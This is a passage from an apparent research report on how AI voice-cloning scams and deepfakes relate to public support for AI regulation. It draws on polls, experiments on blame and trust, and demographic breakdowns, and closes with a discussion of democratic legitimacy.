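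Repeated coverage of an AI incident may reach only people who follow AI news. In focus groups for Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), most participants had never heard of the Hugging Face hack, although it was among the most alarming AI incidents of the summer.

Kuran and Sunstein worried that a cascade can push public worry, and then regulation, far out of proportion to the evidence, even when the risk is real. With AI scams, it is hard to tell how much worry or regulation the evidence justifies, because victims often can't tell whether AI was involved.

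### Opinion before and after a prominent case

If vivid cases drive demand for AI rules, support should jump after one. To test this, pollsters need to ask similar people the same question shortly before and shortly after a case. The polls described so far don't do this for the early 2026 controversy over sexual images that people made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, so they can't show whether it changed opinion. The Pew Research Center has a long-running question about AI, but asks it too infrequently to isolate the effect of a single event. Pew found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, up from 37% in 2021, but many events in those four years could have contributed to the rise.

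Ordinary polls would also miss all but a large jump. If about 70% of people support a rule, the margin of error for the change between two polls of 1,000 people is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.04

or 4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 2.5 points, the size of the change between Annenberg's two waves in 2026, a pollster would need more than 5,000 people in each poll. Interviewing the same people twice would require fewer.

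In a famous case from January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that used a cloned voice of President Joe Biden to urge them not to vote in the primary. Yan and colleagues had done their survey five months earlier, when 83% of respondents were already concerned about AI and election misinformation. The calls therefore can't have created that concern or spread it to many more people, but they may have strengthened it or turned it into support for a particular rule.

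The Engagious focus groups hint that a real case can persuade people who are not yet convinced. The consultancy first tried a script that referred to Musk and to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Participants found its warnings about future AI far-fetched. After more details of the Hugging Face hack came out, the consultants replaced those references with the story of the hack. By their account, the new script was much more persuasive, and many participants were horrified. But focus groups are small, the consultants did not assign participants to the scripts at random, other news may have affected the second round, and the hack was not a fraud.

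### Party leaders and AI companies

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party or other prominent figure that people use to form an opinion. These cues should have a strong influence when people know little about an issue, and few people know much about AI. When Battiston and colleagues asked people how systems like ChatGPT work and offered three answers, only 24% chose the right one, fewer than expected from guessing.

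Battiston and colleagues randomly showed most of their 11,418 respondents a fictitious political statement about AI, automation and jobs. A pessimistic statement with a promise to protect workers raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. A balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. The statements also brought people's views closer together. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who were initially positive about the technology, and the optimistic one had more effect on those who were initially negative.

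However, the statements were not attributed to a real party or leader, and doing so might have divided people. The results show that voters respond to a political argument about AI when they don't know whose side it comes from. That response may not lead to action. Almost 43% of respondents said they intended to sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% signed one.

The American dispute over preemption, a federal measure to stop states from regulating AI, provides a sharper test. After Republican leaders twice failed to get it through Congress, President Donald Trump signed an executive order favouring a national framework that would burden AI companies as little as possible. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) argues that Trump's actions have divided the parties over AI. If so, Republican voters should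 have become more supportive of preemption.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption. Each respondent considered a candidate whose party (Democratic or Republican) and position (one of three) were chosen at random, and said whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republican voters in the most Republican states turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption, while those in Democratic states favoured such candidates.

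The experiment shows how a candidate's position on AI changes people's view of the candidate. A test of elite cues would instead measure how a candidate changes people's view of AI rules. Respondents may also not have known that Trump backed preemption. In another part of the survey, Toscano and Stone deliberately presented quotations without the speakers' names. About 60% of respondents agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that AI developers must cultivate moral judgement, and 38% agreed with one by Altman about the benefits of faster science. Repeating the exercise with the names attached would show how much knowing the speaker raises or lowers agreement.

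In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed an experiment that randomly varies both what a message says about AI and who delivers it, so that the two effects can be separated. The experiment covers racial bias, automation and the social effects of chatbots, but not fraud. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an American experiment with 2,142 participants on the environmental effects of AI and found that positive messages lowered support for regulation. Companies that advertise the benefits of AI might therefore weaken support for regulation, whatever people think of the companies.

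Cues from politicians don't always change people's views, even on a subject that already divides the parties. In an Oxford master's thesis, Berry showed Americans made-up tweets attributed to politicians of their own party and found no consistent effect on participants' views about regulating online speech. Many Americans also seem unsure where the parties stand on AI. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump.

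According to The Washington Times (2026), Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but two years later Democrats' views were far more negative. Cues from a president who champions the industry could explain the change, or Democrats could have a general dislike of companies seen as close to him. That dislike would turn them against AI firms even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

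### Would a victim still follow the party?

No study appears to have tested whether personal experience of AI scams weakens the influence of elite cues. It might, because someone who has heard a convincing copy of their daughter's voice has firsthand evidence and may be harder to persuade that AI needs no rules. But they can't judge from that experience whether licensing developers would work better than tougher policing, and on that question they may rely on their party as much as anyone else does.

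A researcher could test this by telling a random half of 4,000 people that their party's leader opposes a rule on voice cloning, then comparing the effect on scam victims with the effect on everyone else. The small number of victims would again make the comparison imprecise. If 6% of participants had lost money to a scam in the past year, the margin of error for the difference between the two effects would be about 13 percentage points. It would fall to about 6 points if the researcher instead compared people who have a relative outside their household who was scammed, as 44% of American adults did in Gallup's survey, with people who don't. That would be precise enough to detect a difference if the message shifted other people's support by 10 points but had no effect on victims' relatives.

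## Blame and trust: developers, platforms, banks and the state

Someone who loses money to a cloned voice can blame many parties besides the fraudster, and each suggests a different remedy. People who blame the bank may want refunds, those who blame the phone company or a platform may want it to block scammers, and those who blame themselves may want no new law. Only blame for the company that made the cloning tool leads directly to rules on AI developers.

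Social scientists use the term "attribution of responsibility" for judgments about both who caused a harm and who should fix it, and people can answer the two questions differently. Ipsos' *Americans want banks to do more to prevent scams* describes a poll about scams in which people hand over the money themselves. Respondents were more likely to hold the victim mostly or entirely responsible than the bank. Only 17% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans mainly blamed the bank, yet 96% of respondents thought there were steps banks should take to prevent scams.

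People might therefore want rules on AI developers because they think developers are in a good position to prevent fraud, even if they don't blame developers for it.

### Whom people hold responsible for scams

Americans look first to banks for protection from scams. AP-NORC (2026) asked in a February 2026 poll how much responsibility four groups have for preventing online scams, and how much people trust various organisations to help victims who report to them. ABA Banking Journal (2025), a trade publication for bankers, reported another survey asking who should keep consumers safe from scams. The table shows the American answers. The AP-NORC columns count people who answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit".

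| | Responsible for preventing scams (AP-NORC) | Should keep consumers safe (ABA Banking Journal) | Trusted to help victims (AP-NORC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial companies | 65% | 76% | 47% |
| Social media and other tech companies | 58% | 74% | 6% |
| Individuals | 57% | 64% | not asked |
| The federal government | 54% | 62% | 24% (federal law enforcement) |

AP-NORC's last three groups are nearly tied, given the margin of error of 4 points. Most people evidently think several parties share the job.

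The AP-NORC poll did not offer AI developers or phone companies as answers, so it cannot show how many people hold them responsible. Respondents to the other survey may have counted AI developers as "tech companies", but they may instead have been thinking of Facebook.

People assign developers much more responsibility when the question is about AI. In the UK survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 58% said the companies developing AI should be most responsible for ensuring that people use it safely, and the same share said an independent regulator should be. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. Those answers, like the 88% support for a power to stop dangerous AI products, cover all uses of AI, from driverless cars to chatbots. Someone who supports stopping a dangerous medical system might not support stopping a voice-cloning product that also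 has honest customers.

The wording matters just as much for Gallup's finding that 82% of American adults think the government is doing too little about scams. The question was about action "to prevent scammers from reaching individuals", which sounds more like blocking calls and advertisements than testing AI models. Gallup suggests that frequent scam attempts probably influence people's views on the need for remedies. It asked the same people about scam attempts and government action, so it could test this, but its report breaks down the answers by party, not by exposure.

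### What victims do after a scam

Most victims report scams to organisations that might return their money. In Gallup's survey, victims told at least one organisation about 79% of the scams that cost households money in 2025. They went to a bank or other financial institution in 55% of cases, to a payment app in 25% and to state or local police in 18%. Only 13% of cases reached the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer fraud, or federal law enforcement.

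These reports are poor evidence of whom victims blame. A customer may call the bank because it can still stop the transfer, even if they think the bank did nothing wrong. Most companies whose software might have cloned the voice have no comparable fraud desk, and the victim would first have to know which company to call.

Among victims who reported a scam, 53% were dissatisfied with the outcome and 30% were satisfied. Satisfaction was 34% for reports to banks and 19% for reports to federal authorities, although only 59 respondents described a federal report. Victims went to federal authorities more often after larger losses, so some of the difference may reflect the size of the loss rather than the quality of the help. Victims recovered nothing in two-thirds of all cases.

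Among victims who told no organisation, common reasons were that they did not think a report would get their money back (75%), did not think it would help stop future scams (64%) or did not know where to report (58%). Gottfried and colleagues found in a Pew survey that only 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack had told law enforcement, though the share was 42% among those whose finances had suffered a great deal or a fair amount.

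Gallup's interviews with 20 victims and members of their households show how widely blame can spread. One woman who bought from a fraudulent advertisement had assumed that Facebook checked its sponsored advertisements. Another, who had taken a fake job as a secret shopper, was afraid that the police would charge her with theft. Adam Pratter, who sent money to someone on a dating app claiming to be a soldier overseas, told the Associated Press that banks and social media companies had a responsibility to help victims. He wanted federal regulation to get people their money back, a demand that a poll about AI safety standards would not capture.

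### When jurors blame the AI itself

Even people who blame the technology may not blame the company behind it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. In one case, fraudsters cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos to fake a kidnapping, and her husband did not check whether the call was genuine.

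Participants assigned some fault to the AI in 15.6% of their answers about the fake kidnapping. They did so much more often when an AI system had leaked a manuscript (39.6%) or lost a company's data (37.1%). Perhaps people see a voice cloner as a tool that someone uses, and an AI that deletes files by itself as more at fault. But Nguyen and colleagues also wrote the kidnapping case so that the deploying company did nothing to cause the harm, so the result is weak evidence of how people would judge a company that sold a cloning tool without basic safeguards.

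The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. In the manuscript case, three participants had started with the same answer, and each reacted differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
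| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Participant B divided each of the other three shares by 0.85, which kept them in proportion and brought the total back to 100%. Participant C moved blame onto the victim and the user, and even reduced the company's share.

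Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. If the company is expected to absorb the AI's whole share, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If participants may instead keep the other shares in the same proportion to each other, as participant B did, it occurred in only 26 of 95 (27%). The second figure better measures a real shift of blame away from companies, but it may still be somewhat too high. Some people change their numbers whenever they are asked again, and the study had no comparison group that divided the blame twice without the new information. Only about 15 of the 97 answers concerned the cloned voice.

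Earlier research cited by Nguyen and colleagues is mixed on whether people hold developers responsible for harm caused by AI. In one experiment, people who read about a moral violation by an AI judged the AI more harshly, but not the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another, people expected developers to pay more than users for harm that machines had caused. Someone who thinks the developer is hardly to blame may still think it should pay, if only because the fraudster is unlikely to.

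Under American liability law, a small share of blame can have very different consequences depending on which rule applies. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and a jury assigns 1% of the fault to the victim, 1% to the maker of the cloning tool and 98% to a fraudster nobody can find. Under proportionate liability, the toolmaker owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full award from any defendant at fault, it owes $99,000. Under contributory negligence, which bars compensation for anyone even slightly at fault, the victim gets nothing. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

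A victim who wants to sue must also identify whom to sue. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of a database of AI incidents, found that both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4% of cases, and that 80% of those cases involved deepfakes. In one, scammers posing as Brad Pitt convinced a French interior decorator that she was in a relationship with him. It is hard to hold an unidentified company responsible, but people can still distrust the industry as a whole.

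### Do scams lower trust in AI developers?

Most Americans distrust the AI industry. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that about six in ten had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had no trust in them at all. The public may trust these leaders less than it trusts their companies.

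Two other surveys asked about the use of AI. A Gallup survey with Bentley University (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust, the share who trust an organisation minus the share who do not. AI companies scored −14, higher than large technology companies (−18), social media (−23) and the federal government.

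None of these figures shows that scams caused the distrust. Quinnipiac did not relate trust to experience of fraud, and the experiments on fake campaign videos did not measure trust in AI companies. The trend doesn't obviously fit the idea either. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in AI companies in both August 2024 and February 2026, although voice cloning became cheaper and more convincing between those dates. Scams may still have lowered trust while something else, such as useful chatbots, raised it.

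Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Either worry can lead people to distrust developers, but a company that loses control of its own model has failed at its main job, and one whose product helps a fraudster may only have failed to check its customers.

Pew may already have the data to test whether scams reduce trust. It drew respondents for its 2025 survey on scams and its 2026 survey on AI from the same panel, so it could check whether people who had lost money to scams were later less confident in AI companies. If 4,000 people answered both surveys and 21% of them had lost money, the margin of error for the difference between those who had lost money and those who hadn't would be about 4 percentage points, before adjusting for weighting. Some of them probably also answered the confidence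 question in August 2024, and those answers would help separate people who lost trust because of a scam from people who were already distrustful.

### Laws that compete with AI regulation

Governments have adopted several remedies for AI scams and deepfakes, and most place the main burden on someone other than the AI developer.

- **UK refunds.** In October 2024, the UK began requiring banks and other payment firms to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost.

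- **Australia's scams framework.** Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025 to make banks, phone companies and digital platforms take reasonable steps against scams. Fines can exceed A$50 million.

- **American robocalls.** In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under an existing law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them.

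- **The Take It Down Act.** This American law, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not cover financial fraud.

- **EU labels.** The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic content in a form that machines can detect. It also requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them.

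The British rule helps victims of voice cloning because they are entitled to a refund without having to prove that AI was involved. It also gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. But it doesn't cover cash payments, and it leaves the cloning tool on the market.

Of the five, only the EU's labelling duty clearly binds companies that make AI systems. Even if a fraudster discloses nothing, the provider's hidden mark could survive in the recording, and a phone company or platform could look for it. This would work only if the fraudster used a tool from a company that complied, and did not remove the mark.

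Developers may also face claims for damages. Nguyen and colleagues note that an EU directive applies strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence, to AI products released from 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but a scam victim who has lost only money has no claim under it.

Americans seem to like almost any of these remedies. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports an online poll that Ipsos conducted in August 2025. The shares who agreed or strongly agreed were:

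- 84% that individuals should be protected from unauthorised AI copies of their voice and likeness
- 84% that AI-generated content on social media should carry clear labels and watermarks
- 81% that platforms should have to remove unauthorised deepfakes
- 79% that platforms should offer a way to contest such copies
- 75% that individuals should have the right to license their voice and likeness for AI training

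The first statement is the closest to a rule against voice cloning, but like Third Way's item on protecting victims, it does not specify who must provide the protection. Respondents also agreed or disagreed with each statement separately, which tends to produce high agreement and does not make them choose between the statements. A better test would ask people to choose between refunds, removal duties and rules for developers, given a fixed budget or a single bill to pass.

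A removal duty may be popular partly because people don't expect platforms to act without one. When Sippy and colleagues asked British adults in 2024 whom they trusted to detect deepfakes reliably, 54% chose fact-checking organisations, 25% the UK government and 14% social media platforms.

### When people distrust the regulator too

People who distrust companies have a reason to want regulation, but they may lose that reason if they also distrust the government. A scam could cause both kinds of distrust. A victim who finds the technology frightening and then gets no help from the police may see more need for rules but be less confident that anyone will enforce them.

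The Swiss survey of attitudes to deepfakes gives a rough idea of how the two effects might compare. Each additional point of trust in institutions was associated with 0.09 points more support for regulation, compared with 0.33 points for perceived risk to the media. If both associations were causal, the effect of a scam through these two routes would be:

change in support = 0.33 × rise in perceived risk − 0.09 × fall in trust

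A scam that raised perceived risk by half a point and lowered trust by a full point would still increase support by about 0.08 points. Support would fall only if trust dropped almost four times as much as perceived risk rose.

That calculation probably overstates support for regulation, because the experiment with the balanced article on disinformation suggests that perceived risk has less influence than the Swiss association implies. If the true effect of perceived risk were close to zero, even a small loss of trust could outweigh it. A loss of trust in the state might also shift people's support from government rules to self-regulation by companies without changing their total score on the Swiss scale.

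Americans have little confidence in the government's handling of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In September, Labow reported for AP-NORC that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A CBS News poll found that most Americans doubted government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately.

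Many of the same people still want more regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little. If both figures are accurate and opinion changed little between the surveys, at least about a third of Americans (67% + 68% − 100%) must hold both views. Someone can hold both because they think the government has regulated badly by doing too little.

*People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, published by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, treats public support for regulation alongside distrust of regulators as a paradox. The article is by the executive director of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that surveyed people in 33 countries in October 2024. The Future of Free Speech (2025) reports strong support for letting governments and technology companies restrict generative AI. Joint regulation by both was the most popular option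 in every country except Taiwan.

The 33-country survey is good evidence of demand for regulation, but the article takes its figures on distrust from other polls. One figure comes from Pew's polling of Americans. Another comes from a May 2025 FIRE poll, in which 69% were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. The director writes that the 33-country survey confirms Pew's finding globally, but he supports this by citing the survey's result on joint regulation, which people favored. Wanting the government to regulate is hardly a sign of distrusting it. It could be one if people want governments and companies to monitor each other, but the published summary does not report a question about trust in regulators.

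Pew's and FIRE's questions also measure different fears. A person who thinks the government will regulate AI ineffectively may want stronger rules, while a person who thinks it will abuse its powers may want weaker ones. A scam seems more likely to produce the first fear, since the victim has seen the state do too little. The second fear has more to do with censorship, and the questions in the 33-country survey were largely about offensive content and political deepfakes. Even the director, who opposes broad restrictions on what AI can generate, says laws should prohibit using it for fraud.

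Distrust may therefore affect which rules people choose more than whether they want any. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet "independent" safety standards, even if that slowed development. The regulator offered to UK respondents was also an independent one. People who doubt officials may also prefer an automatic refund or the right to sue, because neither depends on an agency deciding to act.

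## Differences by age, sex, income and party

Scams do not seem to drive support for AI rules in a simple way, because the groups that scammers hit hardest are often not the most worried or the most supportive of regulation. This mismatch is clearest for age.

### Age

Young and old Americans lost money to scams at similar rates in 2025, according to Gallup, but older people saw scams as a much bigger threat. The two groups' views on AI itself differ far less. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports nearly equal support for regulating AI among the youngest and oldest adults. The table compares the youngest and oldest groups in four American surveys.

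| | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Have ever lost money to an online scam or attack (Gottfried and colleagues) | 26% (18–29) | 15% (65+) |
| Say they know at least a fair amount about avoiding one (Gottfried and colleagues) | 78% (18–29) | 64% (65+) |
| Call scams a major threat (Gallup) | 51% (18–39) | 80% (60+) |
| Give the federal government a lot of responsibility for blocking online scams (AP-NORC) | 50% (under 30) | 67% (60+) |
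| Favour regulating AI (Axios) | 56% (18–29) | 58% (65+) |

Older people have some reason to worry more, since AP-NORC found that they are more likely to receive scam attempts every day. Among people who receive attempts, 21% of those aged 60 or over had encountered a scammer impersonating a friend or relative, compared with 6% of those under 30. Voice cloning is well suited to that kind of fraud. Whether older or younger people are more exposed depends on whether one counts attempts or losses.

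Beliefs about which age groups are vulnerable probably matter too. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 84% of Americans thought people aged 65 and over were extremely or very likely to fall for an online scam, and 22% thought so of people aged 30 and under. Only 15% of 18- to 29-year-olds thought their own age group was that vulnerable, though 26% had already lost money themselves. This looks like the third-person effect, in which people think others are more easily influenced than they are.

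Older Americans look to businesses as well as the state for protection. The age gap in AP-NORC's poll was widest for banks and credit card companies. Among people aged 60 or over, 77% expected these companies to block scams, compared with 55% of those under 30.

In the UK, young people encounter far more deepfakes than older people but are less likely to want a regulator in charge of AI safety. Exposure to fraud follows a different age pattern. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 57% of 65- to 74-year-olds said they had encountered financial fraud that may have involved AI, compared with 58% of all adults.

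Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) analysed the same British respondents in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, written for the British Social Attitudes series. Among people aged 55 and over, the odds of saying that laws would make them more comfortable with AI were about 1.5 times those among 18- to 34-year-olds, after adjusting for income, education, ethnicity, digital skills and political views. In the Swiss deepfake survey, support for regulation also rose slightly with age, by roughly 0.01 points per year of age on the seven-point scale.

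Young Americans may support AI regulation about as much as older Americans do because they have other worries about AI. The Washington Times cites a poll in which 42% of Generation Z respondents expected AI to harm their job opportunities.

### Why averages for age groups can mislead

The British figures can't show whether encountering deepfakes makes people less keen on regulators, because they are averages for groups. Drawing conclusions about individuals from such averages is called the ecological fallacy. The invented figures below show how this reasoning can go wrong. Each age group has 1,000 people, and "exposed" means having encountered a deepfake.

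| | Exposed | Support for a regulator among the exposed | Support among the unexposed | Support in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 800 | 55% | 45% | 53% |
| 60 and over | 300 | 80% | 70% | 73% |
| Both groups | 1,100 | 62% | 64% | 63% |

In this example, younger people are more exposed to deepfakes than older people and less supportive of AI regulation. Yet within each age group, support is 10 percentage points higher among exposed people than among unexposed people. Younger people are less supportive overall because they have a lower opinion of regulators, for reasons unrelated to deepfakes.

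The bottom row shows that the problem remains if a researcher has data on individuals but ignores age. Overall, exposed people are 2 points less supportive than unexposed people because most exposed people are young. Comparing people of the same age would reveal the 10-point difference.

But the group totals don't show that exposure raises support either. The same totals, 53% among young people and 73% among older people, could occur if exposed people were less supportive in both age groups. For example, support could be 50% among exposed young people and 65% among unexposed ones, and 66% among exposed older people and 76% among unexposed ones.

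This problem is a reason to distrust comparisons based only on published British and American age breakdowns, including the first table's comparison of worry about scams with support for AI rules. Worried people may want AI rules more than unworried people of the same age, even though the two age groups want them equally. The problem does not explain why Vogler and colleagues found no link between contact with deepfakes and support for regulation in Switzerland, because their model adjusted for age.

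### Sex

British men were significantly more likely than women to report every type of online harm in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, but they were also more likely to think that the benefits of AI outweighed their concerns for nearly all the uses it covered. Men were also more positive about AI in the United States, where Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* reports that 49% of adults had a favourable view of it, compared with 57% of men and 63% of men under 55.

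One possible explanation is that women who fear becoming targets share fewer photos and opinions online and so encounter fewer harms. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute suggest this but did not have the data to test it. If they are right, worry reduces exposure, so a simple comparison could find that the least exposed people are the most worried, even if every encounter with a deepfake increases worry.

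Men may also spend more time on sites where deepfakes circulate, or be more willing to say that a suspicious video was fake. A survey that asked people how they use the internet, and whether fear had led them to use it less, could help separate these explanations.

In Switzerland, women saw more personal risk from deepfakes than men did (4.22 versus 3.88 on the seven-point scale). The 0.34-point difference is statistically significant but only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Vogler and colleagues found no such difference in perceived risk to politics, the media or the economy.

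Women's extra worry is unlikely to change their views on regulation much. Perceived personal risk was only weakly linked to support, so the 0.34-point gap in perceived risk corresponds to a difference of about 0.02 points in support. With risk and the other measured factors held constant, men and women did not differ significantly in support for regulation (b = −0.06 for men, p = .414).

What may differ is how women's beliefs combine. The signs of a second-person effect among women come from an extra analysis that Vogler and colleagues ran. For men, believing that deepfakes influence other people went with slightly more support, however much they thought deepfakes influenced themselves. For women, the strength of that link depended on the influence they saw on themselves:

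extra support per point of influence on others = 0.07 + 0.05 × (influence on self − 3.53)

The average rating of influence on oneself is 3.53. Among women who give the highest rating, 7, support is 0.24 points higher for each extra point of influence on others, while among those who give the lowest, 1, it is 0.06 points lower.

This is weak evidence that women who feel personally affected want more protection. The published model predicts as much support from women who think deepfakes influence nobody as from women who think deepfakes strongly influence everybody. It puts both groups about 0.35 points above women with average answers, assuming the same perceived risks. Vogler and colleagues acknowledge that women with low ratings on both questions were also fairly supportive. They had not registered this analysis in advance, and the difference between men and women was only just significant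 (p = .043), so it could easily be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that women may be thinking of deepfake pornography, which mostly targets them. This is plausible, but the survey had no question about sexual images. The influence questions were about people's opinions, and a woman who fears a fake nude picture of herself is hardly worried that it will change her opinions. If sexual deepfakes explain women's support, that support has little to do with fraud, and a law against such images might satisfy them without a rule on voice cloning.

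### Income, education and ethnicity

Poorer and less educated Americans are more likely to lose money to scams. According to Gallup's figures for 2025 in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026), scammers took money from 7% of adults without a bachelor's degree and 4% of those with one. The rate was 9% among Hispanic adults, 8% among Black adults and 5% among White adults.

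Income differences depend on what counts as a scam. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 26% of lower-income adults had ever lost money to an online scam or attack, compared with 15% of upper-income adults. But upper-income adults were more likely to have had fraudulent charges on a card (54% versus 43%), and with all six types of incident counted together, the income groups had almost equal rates. The Aspen Institute (2025) also reports that adults earning under $25,000 were as likely to be scam victims in 2024 as those earning over $100,000. It found that 33% of adults had experienced a scam within a year, over five times Gallup's figure, so its definition is evidently much broader than Gallup's.

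The same loss also hurts poorer households more. Among scammed households earning less than $80,000 a year, 58% told Gallup that the scam caused severe or moderate financial hardship, compared with 46% of all scammed households. The median loss was $500, and Gallup cites a Federal Reserve estimate that 31% of adults could not use savings to cover an unexpected expense of more than $500.

None of these surveys links losses to views on AI rules. British evidence suggests that the groups with the highest loss rates in the United States may not be the most supportive of regulation. Sippy and colleagues found that the odds of saying laws would make them more comfortable with AI were about 1.7 times as high for people with a monthly household income above £1,500, adjusted for household size, as for poorer people. If 65% of poorer people said so, for example, about 76% of richer people would. People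 with basic digital skills and people with degrees were also more likely to choose laws. Black and Asian respondents did not differ significantly from others, but the estimates for them were imprecise.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that, for most uses of AI, poorer people in Britain were less likely to think the benefits outweighed their concerns, even after adjusting for age, education and other factors. They may doubt that a law would protect people like them. The question's tick-box format may also have contributed. Richer and more skilled people were also more likely to tick the box for approval by a government regulator, so they may have ticked more boxes overall. The researchers could check this by counting each person's ticks.

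Differences in losses between groups, such as the 3-percentage-point gap between Americans with and without a degree, are too small to affect group opinion much. Gallup notes that demographics poorly predict who became a victim.

### Party and political outlook

More Democrats (87%) than Republicans (76%) told Gallup that the government was doing too little to prevent scams. The gap probably reflects opinions of the government more than opinions of scams, because Gallup found little or no difference between the parties in how harmful they considered the financial consequences of a scam. A Republican was president at the time, and people tend to judge a government more kindly when their own party runs it. This tendency could also explain why, in the 2025 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, slightly more Democrats (72%) than Republicans (66%) said the federal government was doing a bad job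 of reducing online scams.

Trust in the government's ability to regulate AI fits this explanation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a reversal of the parties' earlier positions. The Washington Times reports another Pew finding, that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well.

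Whether Republicans or Democrats are more supportive of AI rules depends on the question. In the Vanderbilt poll, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, Axios reports. But in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 76% of Democrats supported a formal review of advanced models before wide release, compared with 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. That poll came about a week after President Trump asked developers to submit their models for review voluntarily, so some Democrats may have seen a formal process as an alternative to his policy.

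Majorities of both parties supported regulation in both polls. Sippy and colleagues cite earlier American research that found conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight of it.

In Britain, Sippy and colleagues compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian. In the British Social Attitudes series, the libertarian-authoritarian scale measures views on social order and tradition rather than economics. The table shows the share of each group who said each measure would make them more comfortable with AI.

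| | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that prohibit some uses of AI and guide the rest | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| Assurance that a government regulator has found the AI acceptable | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

The researchers conclude that income and digital skills predict these answers better than political views do. But their coefficients are hard to compare, because the income coefficient is the difference between two groups, while the politics coefficients are the difference for one point on a scale. The 10-point gap between libertarians and authoritarians on laws is about as large as the gap the income coefficient implies.

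That gap may seem surprising, since one might expect people with authoritarian views to welcome more rules. They were also more positive than libertarians about police use of facial recognition, which suggests that many see AI as a way to keep order. Some may prefer harsher sentences for fraudsters to rules for developers, but respondents did not have that option.

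## Does support born of scams make AI policy more legitimate?

A policy is legitimate if citizens have good reason to accept it, including those who preferred a different one. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from doing what citizens want, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems.

A policy can have input legitimacy without output legitimacy, or the reverse. Suppose most voters want a ban on voice-cloning software and the government passes one, but fraudsters keep cloning voices with software from abroad. The ban has input legitimacy but little output legitimacy. A rule that makes phone companies block calls from forged numbers might be the reverse. Few voters have heard of such a rule, let alone asked for it, but it could prevent a lot of fraud.

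Someone who wants governments to act on demand that comes from scams could argue as follows:

1. Citizens are competent witnesses to the harms they suffer.
2. A democracy should respond to harms that are widely felt.
3. AI fraud is widely felt.
4. Therefore, victims' demands give rules on AI a democratic basis.

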